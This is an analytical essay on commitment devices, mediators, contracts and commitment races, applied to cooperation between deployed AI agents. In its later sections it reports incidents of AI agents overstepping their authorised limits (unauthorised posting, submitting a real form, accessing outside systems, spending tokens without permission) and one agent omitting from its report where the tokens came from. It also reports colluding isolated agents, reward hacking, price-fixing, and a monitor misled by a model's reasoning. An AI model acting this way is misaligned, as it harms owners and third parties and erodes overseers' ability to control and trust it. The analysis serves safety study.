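Tewolde and colleagues found that in most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The exceptions were mediators in the Public Goods Game and contracts in the Trust Game. All players then signed the winning contract even more often. Delegation was less reliable, mainly because of GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best option but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable".

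Some proposed mediators gave players a good reason to refuse to delegate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, and the share was about 22% lower in the other two games. A sample prompt in the paper contains a mediator that does not make this an equilibrium, because it cooperates on a player's behalf even when no one else delegates.

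A right to refuse protects only a player who can recognise a bad contract, and other models would have done better to refuse more often. A score above 1, such as Gemini's under contracts, means that a model earned more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, which leaves less for the others. In the Public Goods Game, Claude averaged 0.85 points with contracts, less than the roughly 1 point it could have had if everyone had defected. That average varied widely between runs, with an error of 0.62, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

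### When successful models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also ran replicator dynamics, in which successful models become more common, for 1,000 steps, starting with equal shares of all six models. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, died out. The average rose to 1.00 with mediators and to 0.999 with contracts. Models that turned down useful mediators earned less and became rarer, which removed most of the difference between the two mechanisms.

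The simulation could only change the shares of six existing models, so it could not produce a new one that specialised in writing contracts for others to sign by mistake, or in refusing when refusal hurts the others most. The models' explanations for their choices mostly referred to their own payoff, in line with their instructions.

An optional agreement can also hinder cooperation. As a check, CoopEval includes the Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and gives each player 5. The models averaged 3.67 without a mechanism, 4.71 with mediators and 4.33 with contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B each averaged only 3.53 with contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

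In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts did well in the main games because they state the changed incentives openly, whereas agents have to interpret a record of past behaviour. He also cautions that the study compares particular versions of each mechanism, and that the success of mediators and contracts may depend on the rounds of proposing and voting. Those rounds gave the models a single agreement to accept or refuse. Without such a procedure, agents would first have to find an agreement to consider.

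## When commitments are made and whether they can be revised

CoopEval also fixed the order of events. The models proposed, voted, accepted and acted, and none could go back a step. Every commitment model has a timetable of this kind. In a program game, it runs as follows:

1. Each player writes a program without seeing anyone else's.
2. All the players submit their programs.
3. The programs read each other.
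4. Each program selects an action, and the actions take place.

The programs receive information about each other in step 3, too late for the players to use it. Device games follow the same order, with the response function *R* replacing steps 3 and 4. In mediated games and contract models, players see the mediator's rule or the proposed contract before they decide whether to take part.

### How simultaneous commitments can react to each other

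In 1971, Nigel Howard tried to give rules such as "I do whatever you do" a clear meaning in simultaneous games by building a hierarchy of *metagames*. As Kalai and colleagues describe it, each player chooses an action at the lowest level and, at every higher level, a rule for responding to the opponent's rules one level down.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has two actions, so there are four rules for responding to the other player's action: always cooperate, always defect, match it, or do the opposite. There are 16 rules for responding to those four, and 65,536 for responding to those 16. Each rule responds to something definite, but the hierarchy never ends. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this complexity may be why Howard's model has had few applications.

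Kalai and colleagues' own model needs only one level, because devices respond to each other and not to each other's actions. For the two shops that each promise to undercut the other by $50, the model treats an advertisement as a posted price plus a rule for responding to the rival's posted price. If both shops post $500, each charges $50 less than the other's posted price, or $450. Neither is cheaper than the other, but both have done what their advertisements specified.

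This works only if both advertisements are final. A shop that could change its posted price after reading the rival's would have a reason to start undercutting again.

### Committing in turn

If one player commits before the other, the order can decide how they share the gains from cooperation. The following calculation, which is not from the literature, uses the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0. Row commits first, and Column reads Row's commitment before choosing its own. Row submits this rule:

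> If Column commits to cooperate, cooperate with probability *p*. Otherwise, defect.

If Column cooperates, it gets 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so it expects 2*p*. It gets at most 1 by doing anything else, so it accepts if *p* is just above 1/2. Row then expects 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*, just under 2.5.

| Row's offer *p* | Row's payoff if Column accepts | Column's payoff if it accepts | Does Column accept? |
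|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 0.51 | 2.49 | 1.02 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.8 | No, and both get 1 |

The payoffs (2.5, 1) are at a corner of the region the folk theorem allows, so players who submit programs simultaneously could reach them too. But those players could also settle on 2 each, which a selfish Row that commits first has no reason to offer.

Column would do better to choose its commitment without first reading Row's. If Column had already submitted the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, Row could do no better than submit the same program, and both would get 2.

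*Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026) reports an experiment based on the ultimatum game, in which players could commit themselves before the bargaining began. A responder who alone can commit faces the same incentives as the proposer in an ordinary ultimatum game. According to an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, these responders exploited their position less than theory predicts and less than ordinary proposers did. In the later rounds, the players who could commit reached almost full efficiency, while those in the ordinary game continued to lose a significant part of the possible gains.

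Hang and Wen find a similar pattern in a model of bargaining in which everyone must consent. If the players commit one after another, they agree immediately, and the first to commit successfully in effect becomes the proposer.

### Committing one move at a time

In a game with several moves, players can commit to some moves before others. In *Sequential Commitment Games*, Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2015) imagine a mediator who knows who moves when but not how the players value the outcomes. Before play begins, the mediator goes through the decision points in a fixed order and asks the player who moves at each to commit to an action. Players may decline, but any commitment they make is public and irreversible.

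A badly chosen order can leave both players worse off than necessary. In one of their examples, Player 1 goes left or right and Player 2 then picks one of two outcomes:

| | Player 2's first option | Player 2's second option |
|---|---|---|
| **After left** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **After right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose the mediator asks Player 1 first. If Player 1 commits to left, Player 2 takes (1, 4). If Player 1 declines to commit, Player 2 commits to the first option in both rows, and Player 1 goes left to avoid getting 0. Player 1 therefore commits to right, which leads to (2, 2), although both players would prefer (3, 3).

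Arieli and colleagues prove that a suitable order prevents this in every two-player game of this kind if neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. The mediator has to take up each decision point after all the points that can follow it, and finish one branch before starting the next. The result is then *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other outcome is better for both players.

However, it need not be fair. In the example, Player 2 now commits first, again to the first option in both rows, and the outcome is (1, 4). This is efficient because Player 2 can't get more than 4, but Player 1 would have preferred the order that led to (2, 2).

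Two efficient orders can also favour different players. In another of their examples, Player 1 chooses a branch. On the left, Player 1 then picks (1, 2) or (0, 0), and on the right, Player 2 picks (2, 1) or (0, 0). If the mediator starts with the right branch, Player 2 commits to (0, 0) there and gets 2, because Player 1's best remaining outcome is (1, 2). If the mediator starts with the left branch, Player 1 commits to (0, 0) there and gets 2, because Player 2 then has to choose (2, 1).

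The guarantee fails if the players commit simultaneously. Arieli and colleagues give a game in which every equilibrium then yields each player a payoff of 1, although 2 each is possible. The guarantee also fails with four players, according to the abstract of the published version, *Sequential commitment games* (2017). The 2015 paper leaves the three-player case open.

In their four-player example, everyone could get 3 but ends up with 1. The third player commits first and decides whether one branch gives everyone 3 or 1. If the third player makes it worth 3, the fourth player can then commit to an action that leads to 4 for the others and −3 for the third. The third player can deter this only by threatening an outcome that hurts them both. The first player will go along with that threat if the alternative is 1, but not if it is 3. The third player therefore chooses the branch worth 1.

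### First-mover attacks with smart contracts

On a public blockchain, anyone can deploy a smart contract at any time, so no mediator sets the order of deployment. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model a contract as a cut that removes some of its owner's later moves from the game. They show that a game with one contract has the same outcome as a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits before the other. With two contracts, the first player's contract can specify a response to every contract the second player might deploy. They note that being able to deploy first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract.

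*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates the difference with nuclear deterrence. British prime ministers write secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate can deter an enemy who knows about it. But suppose the enemy knows what the letter will contain and has already committed to attack if it orders retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then bring on the attack, while forbidding it would leave the country without a deterrent.

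*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) applies the idea to auctions. In the paper, three bidders compete for two identical items, and the two highest bidders each pay their own bid. If the bidders value an item at $4, $6 and $9 and know each other's valuations, the second and third normally each bid just over $4, which is enough to outbid the first.

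Now the third bidder deploys a contract before the others. The contract bids almost nothing if the other two commit to bidding even less, and otherwise bids just over $4 as before. If they comply, the third bidder wins one item and the other two enter a lottery for the remaining item. The first bidder prefers a half chance of an item to no item. The second bidder also prefers the lottery, because half of $6 is more than the $2 it gains in the normal auction. It would refuse if it valued the item at more than $8.

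The first bidder can also lead the attack by threatening to bid just over $6. Carrying out the threat would mean overpaying by $2, but the other two do better by complying. The table shows the expected gains, ignoring the tiny bids.

| | Normal auction | Third bidder commits first | First bidder commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First bidder** | $0 | $2 | $4 |
| **Second bidder** | $2 | $3 | $3 |
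| **Third bidder** | $5 | $9 | $4.50 |
| **Seller** | $8 | $0 | $0 |

Landis and Schwartzbach show that the attack extends to larger auctions, including the one Ethereum uses to allocate space for transactions, if the bidders' valuations are close enough. The leader can promise free items to a few bidders who would otherwise refuse. The result is theoretical and assumes that bidders know each other's valuations exactly, which they concede is false in practice. The contract is simple, because it only has to check whether the others have deployed exactly the contract it demands.

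Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when players can deploy such contracts in any order. They compared two published escrow schemes with the same purpose and found that only one was resilient. In the other, a seller who commits first can force the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive and lose a deposit. Resilience can be tested efficiently in games with two players who see every move, but testing is computationally intractable in general.

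Later work applies first-commitment attacks to other settings. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) considers the profits from choosing and ordering blockchain transactions. In *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024), the investors who supply a decentralised exchange with funds use a contract called Grim Forker against the body that sets the exchange's fees.

### Commitment races

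If the first to commit has an advantage, every player has a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could lead AI systems to commit before they have thought enough. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such agents will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will themselves give in to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation.

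Row is "first" if Column learns of Row's commitment while Column can still choose, regardless of which of them acted earlier. In the game of Chicken from the previous section, if Row throws out the steering wheel and Column sees it, Column swerves and Row gets 4. If neither driver can see whether the other has thrown out the wheel, doing so is the same as going straight in the original game, where each driver averages only 2 if both randomise.

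Kokotajlo mainly worries that agents will commit without knowing about each other and lock in a disaster. Suppose two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who makes unreasonable demands, but use different formulas to decide which demands are reasonable. When they meet, each treats the other's demand as bullying, and neither can back down. Conditional devices like those in the folk theorem can fail in the same way. If two drivers both want to avoid a crash but choose slightly different plans, their devices don't match, so both cars go straight and both drivers get 0.

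One objection is that a capable system would foresee such an outcome and choose a better commitment. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early also cuts short the thinking that would reveal the better option. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give this some support by showing that finding the best contract is infeasible in general. Another objection is that people seldom carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system could bind itself much more easily than a person, by altering its own code, and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He describes his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", and nobody has yet shown that real systems behave this way.

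In April 2025, the reply *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent system could resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Column could have protected itself from Row's offer in the same way. But if both sides commit without simulating each other, they risk the clash of commitments that worried Kokotajlo. Within days, the reply's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author's narrower remaining claim is that the proposed solution can stop a conflict from escalating if both sides race and their commitments conflict only slightly.

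### Before or after private information arrives

Players may also commit before or after they learn something that the other side doesn't know. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two players needs a favour that raises the recipient's payoff by 3 and lowers the giver's by 1. Before the toss, each expects to gain 1 from a binding promise to help, so both agree to it. If they wait until after the toss, the player who would have to help refuses to make the promise.

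Committing late can be better if the choice of commitment conveys information. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is in one of three places with equal probability. One player lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is where they live. They can't talk, and both have to go to the right place to dig it up. Without commitment devices, they find the treasure at most two-thirds of the time.

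Now each player can choose a stubborn device, which stays at home, or a flexible one, which joins a stubborn opponent but goes to the third place if the opponent is also flexible. A player who knows that the treasure is at their own home chooses the stubborn device, and otherwise chooses the flexible one. Both then always reach the treasure, because a flexible device responds to the opponent's device, which reveals whether the treasure is at the opponent's home.

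*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends the commitment folk theorem to players who commit after learning their private information. The achievable payoffs must also be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player can gain by acting as if its information were different. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) removes this condition by letting devices reveal verified information only to other devices that meet certain terms. In one of its examples, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point. A device can make the inspection conditional on the other side having committed not to exploit what it learns.

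### What a revisable commitment is worth

Suppose Row and Column have submitted matching programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Row can then replace its own. The calculations here are again not from the literature.

Row gains nothing by switching to a program that defects if Column's program reads the replacement before acting. But if Row can switch after Column's last check, Row gets 3 and Column gets 0. Suppose Row has a chance to do this with probability *w*, and Column never has one. Row will always take the chance, so Column expects 2(1 − *w*) from the matching program. Column expects 1 from a program that always defects, so it is willing to cooperate only if *w* is at most 1/2. When *w* is 0.1, Row expects 2.1 and Column expects 1.8.

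Column can be worse off if it is the one who can revise. Suppose Row replaces its matching program with the earlier offer to cooperate 51% of the time. Column's current program defects against that offer, so Column gets 1. If Column can read the offer and revise its program, it will accept because doing so raises its payoff to 1.02, and Row will get 2.49. If Row can see that Column can't revise, Row will keep the matching program, because the offer would get it only 1, and both will get 2. Being able to revise therefore lowers Column's payoff from 2 to 1.02.

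Letting players revise their commitments by mutual consent also weakens punishments. If Row deviates and both programs are about to defect, each player can expect a payoff of 1, and both would rather agree on new programs that cooperate. Row then has little to fear from deviating, and it may hold out for better terms in the new agreement.

Requiring notice solves part of the problem. Compound, a lending platform on Ethereum, uses a *timelock*, which delays approved changes to its smart contracts by at least two days so that users can withdraw first. If Row had to give Column similar notice, Row could no longer switch to defection without Column knowing. Row could still announce a tougher offer and wait for Column to give in.

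### Model updates and version pinning

The owner of a language-model agent can revise it by changing its prompt, tools or model. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can also change the model. To prevent unwanted changes, developers can *pin* a version. OpenAI's documentation distinguishes an alias such as gpt-4o, which may later point to a newer version, from a dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which stays the same. Anthropic has also given its models dated names for this purpose.

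A language model's behavior can change a lot between versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within days because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. A negotiating agent that changed in the same way might well accept offers that its owner expected it to refuse.

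Pinning protects Row from changes its provider makes to the model, but Column is still exposed to changes Row makes. Row can switch versions by editing one line of a configuration file, or change how a pinned model behaves by rewriting the prompt. Attestation can show Column which model and prompt are running only at the moment Column checks, so Column would have to check again just before the agents act, or rely on hardware that blocks any other model or prompt from loading.

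A pinned version also lasts only as long as the provider offers it. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model. Once the model was retired, requests to it would fail. A multi-year agreement between two agents may therefore outlast both models. When Row moves its agent to a successor model, a device that checks for the exact weights will reject the new model, even if Row has acted in good faith. Row can avoid forced retirement by running a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, but it then controls every later change to the agent.

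## Which assumption fails first for deployed AI agents

An owner can break an agreement between agents if it can change its agent at any time, hides what the agent will do, or bribes the guarantor. Which weakness matters most depends on whether "fails first" refers to the assumption that is least true of the agents companies use today or the one whose small failure does the most damage. These may be different assumptions, because an assumption can be far from true and still do little harm.

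### What a small failure costs

Suppose Row and Column have submitted matching programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0. In each line of the table, one thing fails one time in ten and everything else works. Column is always honest, and Row deviates if it gains from deviating. These figures and the later calculations do not come from the literature.

| What goes wrong one time in ten | Does Row stay honest? | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
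|---|---|---|---|
| The guarantor misses an override, and a blocked attempt costs Row nothing | No | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| The guarantor misses an override, and a blocked attempt costs Row 1 | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| The inspection misses a defecting program | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| The inspection rejects an honest program | Yes | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Row can switch programs after Column's last check | No | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Column refuses to commit | Yes | 1.9 | 1.9 |

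Inspection can miss up to half of all defectors and still deter defection. Free overrides and late switches leave no such margin, because Row will defect whenever it can, however rare the chance. But a rare chance lowers Column's expected payoff only slightly, and Column would do better to opt out only if Row could defect more than half the time.

Owners of AI agents are often in that position. A company that controls the data its agent has promised can withhold it every time.

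### Why one weak point is enough

Row needs to defeat only the weakest safeguard. Suppose Column's inspection catches 95% of defecting programs, the guarantor blocks 99% of override attempts but imposes no penalty, and Row has a one-in-ten chance to switch programs after the last check. Row gets 2 if it stays honest. It expects 1.1 from submitting a program that defects, 2.01 from attempting an override and 2.1 from waiting for a chance to switch, so it waits. Improving the inspection to 99.9% wouldn't help Column, because Row plans to switch programs after the inspection.

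Row can also combine methods that carry no penalty when they fail. If it waits for a chance to switch and attempts an override when none comes, its expected payoff is about 2.11.

The agreement therefore fails if any one of the conditions on detection, enforcement, timing and refusal is not met, however strong the safeguards are for the other three.

A penalty that depends on the outcome can deter several kinds of cheating at once. Suppose Row owes damages whenever Column sends its data and Row does not, whether Row overrode its agent, replaced it at the last moment or sent one built to defect. If the expected damages are at least 1, none of these leaves Row better off than honesty would.

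### Why an instruction is not a commitment device

The commitment models treat a player and its program as a single unit. Once a player submits a program, the program does what its text specifies. A company usually instructs its AI agent in ordinary language, so a promise can fail either because the company overrules the agent or because the agent does not follow the company's instructions.

Reports from AI laboratories in 2026 describe several agents that exceeded what their developers had authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a research model that was instructed to post its results only to Slack. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions were to post results on GitHub, and it followed those instead, despite technical restrictions meant to prevent this. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants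 had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. If OpenAI had promised a partner to keep the method secret, its agent would have broken that promise without anyone at the company deciding to.

Anthropic has disclosed a similar case with lower stakes. According to Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control*, the company asked an unreleased model to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version didn't open, or was closed by accident, the model submitted the real form.

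In more serious cases, models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the four that Anthropic investigated, no prompt specified which systems the models could access, so they did not break an explicit limit. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic concluded that its models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task.

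Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to state in every prompt what is in scope, and to phrase limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. It also asks them to isolate the environment from the internet, check the isolation before each test, and run a monitor that can end the exercise. The written limits make a violation less likely, and the isolation and monitor are there in case the model ignores them.

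These incidents probably overstate how often agents disobey in ordinary business. In its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic instructed models to attack something and ran them without the safeguards in its released products. It thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in normal use. Newer models also do better. In a simulation based on the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope.

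A commitment device removes the option to defect, but even a very reliable instruction only makes the agent less likely to defect. If agents sometimes misbehave on their own, an owner who orders a defection can blame the agent.

Outcome-based damages help here too, because they apply whoever was at fault. Suppose Row is honest but its agent defects by accident in 5% of deals, and Row pays Column 2 each time. Row's average payoff falls from 2 to 1.95, and Column's stays at 2. Row bears the loss from its agent's mistakes and gains nothing by inventing an excuse.

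### Four deployments

The weakest assumption depends on where the agents meet and who stands behind the agreement.

| Deployment | Least true today | Most damaging failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Two companies' agents that meet through an API** | Observability: neither side sees the other's weights or prompt. | Enforcement: each owner can override its agent. |
| **Agents on a marketplace that holds escrow** | Observability: the evaluator may misjudge the work. | Enforcement: a dishonest operator can affect every trade. |
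| **Agents trading through smart contracts** | Timing: others can react to an order before it takes effect. | Enforcement: the program can't compel anything off the chain. |
| **Copies of one model run by one company** | Opt-out: the company decides for all of them. | Observability: the company may miss what they arrange among themselves. |

### Agents of two companies that meet through an API

Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. Each agent publishes an *agent card*, a file that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. By design, the agents don't have to reveal their memory, tools or reasoning. A company can sign its agent's card, which proves who published the card but not how the agent will behave.

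Deployed agents are a long way from a program game, in which each player can read the other's program. In 2022, Critch and colleagues wrote that software agents and institutions could increasingly view each other's internal programming, and their results assume that each side sees the other's true operating procedures. But companies have good reasons to hide the prompts and weights of commercial agents built on language models. Duclaux and colleagues describe a more typical case, in which agents may know little more than that they share a model family or a developer.

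The theorem on undetectable deviations applies almost directly to agent cards. Row can rewrite its agent's prompt to produce any action without changing the card. If each company sees only the other's card, the theorem leaves only mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Column could test Row's agent or ask about its intentions, but the laboratories' experience suggests that Column would learn little this way. Anthropic has its models' weights, training data and logs, yet its audits before release did not lead it to expect misbehaviour as severe as it later found. OpenAI concluded from its own case that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

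A model's statements about itself are also weak evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 engaged in price-fixing in a business simulation, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. Even an observed action can make a model look much safer than it is. In one of the four incidents, a model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the record, it continued the attack in most runs.

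Observability is therefore the assumption that is least true between companies, but enforcement is more important to repair. Suppose Column could read Row's agent perfectly and knew that it would decide to send the data. Without a guarantor, Row's staff could still refuse to send it, and Column would be no better off. Now suppose a guarantor could compel delivery or payment, but neither company could see the other's program. A program game would fail, but the companies could still sign a contract with damages or hand their files to a mediator, since neither arrangement requires any knowledge of weights or prompts.

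Experiments support the first half of that comparison. The language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested gained most of the benefits of cooperation through contracts and mediators, without reading each other's code. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts the models negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. In both studies, though, the experimenters' software acted as a guarantor that never failed.

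How badly enforcement fails between companies depends on who they are and how much the deal is worth. If two established companies in the same country exchange valuable data under a written contract, either can sue if the other overrides its agent. For a deal worth a few dollars between agents whose owners are unknown or far away, a lawsuit is not worth the cost, and Row can break its promise without risk. Many of the deals that agents newly make practical may be like this. Wyse and colleagues cite economists who expect agents to greatly reduce the cost of making agreements. If the cost of enforcing them doesn't fall as well, agents could make many agreements that nobody would take to court.

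Contracts also need someone to observe whether each side did its part. Column can easily see whether a file arrived, but not whether the data in it is accurate. If Row promises not to train a model on Column's data and then does it anyway, Column may never find out.

### Agents on a marketplace that holds escrow

A marketplace can solve the payment side of this problem by holding the client's money until an evaluator approves the work, as in the draft standard ERC-8183. The client and the provider don't need to know which model the other uses. This is the strongest support for the view that an agent's inner workings matter less when a guarantor with assets backs the agent.

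The agreement now depends on how well the evaluator judges the work. Suppose a provider can do a job properly at cost *c* for a price *π*, or submit something worthless at no cost. The evaluator wrongly rejects good work with probability *a* and wrongly accepts worthless work with probability *b*. The provider expects (1 − *a*)*π* − *c* from doing the job and *bπ* from cheating, so it does the job if

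*a* + *b* ≤ 1 − *c*/*π*.

| Cost of the job as a share of the price | Largest combined error rate that keeps the provider honest |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 5% |

Competition between providers pushes prices toward costs, so a marketplace needs a much more accurate evaluator when it is competitive than when providers earn a comfortable margin.

The marketplace could also require a deposit from the provider, who loses it if the evaluator rejects the work. When the job costs 95% of the price, a deposit equal to the price raises the tolerable rate of wrongly accepting bad work from 5% to 52.5%. But the deposit also makes wrongful rejections more expensive for honest providers, who break even when the evaluator rejects 2.5% of good work, down from 5% without a deposit. Above 2.5%, they would do better to leave the marketplace.

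As with inspecting programs, the weak point is that *b* is not fixed. A provider that wants to cheat will submit whatever worthless work is most likely to pass. AI systems have a long record of *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the test for a task without doing the task as intended. In another case that OpenAI described, a model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem instead of solving it itself. An evaluator that looked only at the submission could have mistaken a copied answer for the model's own work.

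A human evaluator or a different model may catch more worthless work, but the price of the job has to cover the cost of the evaluation. For small jobs, the client may do better to accept some worthless work than to pay for careful evaluation.

Misjudging a single job harms one client or one provider. Dishonesty by the marketplace operator would be worse, because the operator holds everyone's deposits and may choose the evaluators. It could favour large customers in disputes, or change the rules once agents depend on the marketplace. Participants can leave, but if most clients use a single marketplace, a provider who leaves loses access to them. Refusing the operator's terms then leaves the provider worse off than if the marketplace had never existed.

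### Agents trading through smart contracts

A smart contract can exchange two digital tokens in one transaction, so that either both transfers happen or neither does. Enforcement is nearly perfect for this kind of trade, and each agent can read the contract's code without knowing anything about the other agent.

Timing is a weaker point, because on many public blockchains an order is visible before it takes effect. Suppose an automated trading pool holds 1,000 units each of tokens A and B, and sets prices so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Row's agent signs an order to pay 100 A for at least 85 B. Ignoring fees, the order would normally get 90.9 B.

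Another trader sees the order and gets two trades placed around it:

1. The trader buys B for 35.8 A, which raises the price.
2. Row's agent pays its 100 A and now gets exactly 85 B, the least it had agreed to accept.
3. The trader sells its B back to the pool for 42.9 A, a profit of 7.1 A.

The contract carried out Row's order exactly as signed, so enforcement did not fail. Row lost 5.9 B because a stranger could see the worst price Row would accept from its commitment, in time to act on it. Row could set a stricter limit, but then more of its orders would fail when the price moved for ordinary reasons. It could also hide its orders from other traders by sending them through a private channel, but it would then have to trust whoever runs the channel.

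Traders on public blockchains already profit from reordering transactions. The first-commitment attacks that Landis and Schwartzbach describe also exploit timing, but they remain theoretical.

If the agents trade anything other than digital assets, the contract depends on an oracle to report what happens in the outside world. This link is likely to fail before the timing assumption does, because an oracle can misjudge a delivery just as an evaluator can.

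A blockchain also enforces transactions that nobody authorised. *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* (Tom's Guide) describes a case from June 2026 in which an OpenAI research model needed funds to complete a task on a test network. The model spent tokens from an account it had no permission to use, after reasoning that they had no real value and that their owner had in effect abandoned them. The transaction went through, and the model's final report left out where the funds had come from. OpenAI discovered the incident about three months later.

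The tokens were worthless, and a single case is little evidence of how often agents do this. But it does show that a valid signature isn't always a valid commitment. If an agent signs away its owner's coins without permission, the network still carries out the transfer, and the owner can't reverse it by proving that the agent exceeded its authority. A program that limits how much the agent can spend would at least cap the loss.

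### Copies of one model run by one company

Copies of the same model seem at first to meet the assumptions best. They have the same weights, so if their prompts also match, they could follow the rule of cooperating only with identical programs. The company that runs them can read every prompt and log and can carry out whatever the copies agree to.

The assumption that each player may refuse to commit fits deployed AI agents worst. When a company runs copies of a model as agents, it writes their prompts and can stop, change or replace any copy. An agreement between two copies lasts only as long as the company allows, and neither copy can insist on it or withdraw from it.

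This matters mainly when the company wants the copies to act separately rather than work together, for example when one writes code and another checks it for sabotage. Duclaux and colleagues model this kind of oversight as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent can report the other or stay silent. If both stay silent, the agents have cooperated with each other and the oversight has failed, so the company in effect wants them to stay in the base game.

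Isolation between deployed agents can't be taken for granted. OpenAI found in July 2026 that agents it had meant to isolate from one another had communicated through unauthorised channels and taken part in an attack that "no human directed" (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Duclaux and colleagues point out that some agents even ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational for an agent that cares only about its own task.

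Commitment models do not explain this well. No guarantor enforced the agents' arrangements, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents inspected each other's weights. OpenAI believes the behaviour began as a side effect of training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, they may have cooperated because of this training, without needing a binding agreement. They also sometimes got in one another's way. Anthropic found no coordination in its own four incidents, each of which involved models working alone.

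For the company, the most damaging failure is failing to notice such arrangements. An OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised activity in late May, but its significance was not clear to the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which a Claude model then reviewed.

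Automated monitoring makes searches on that scale possible, but monitors can make mistakes. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught its three main incidents. They missed the most serious one because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. Monitors that could block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behaviour.
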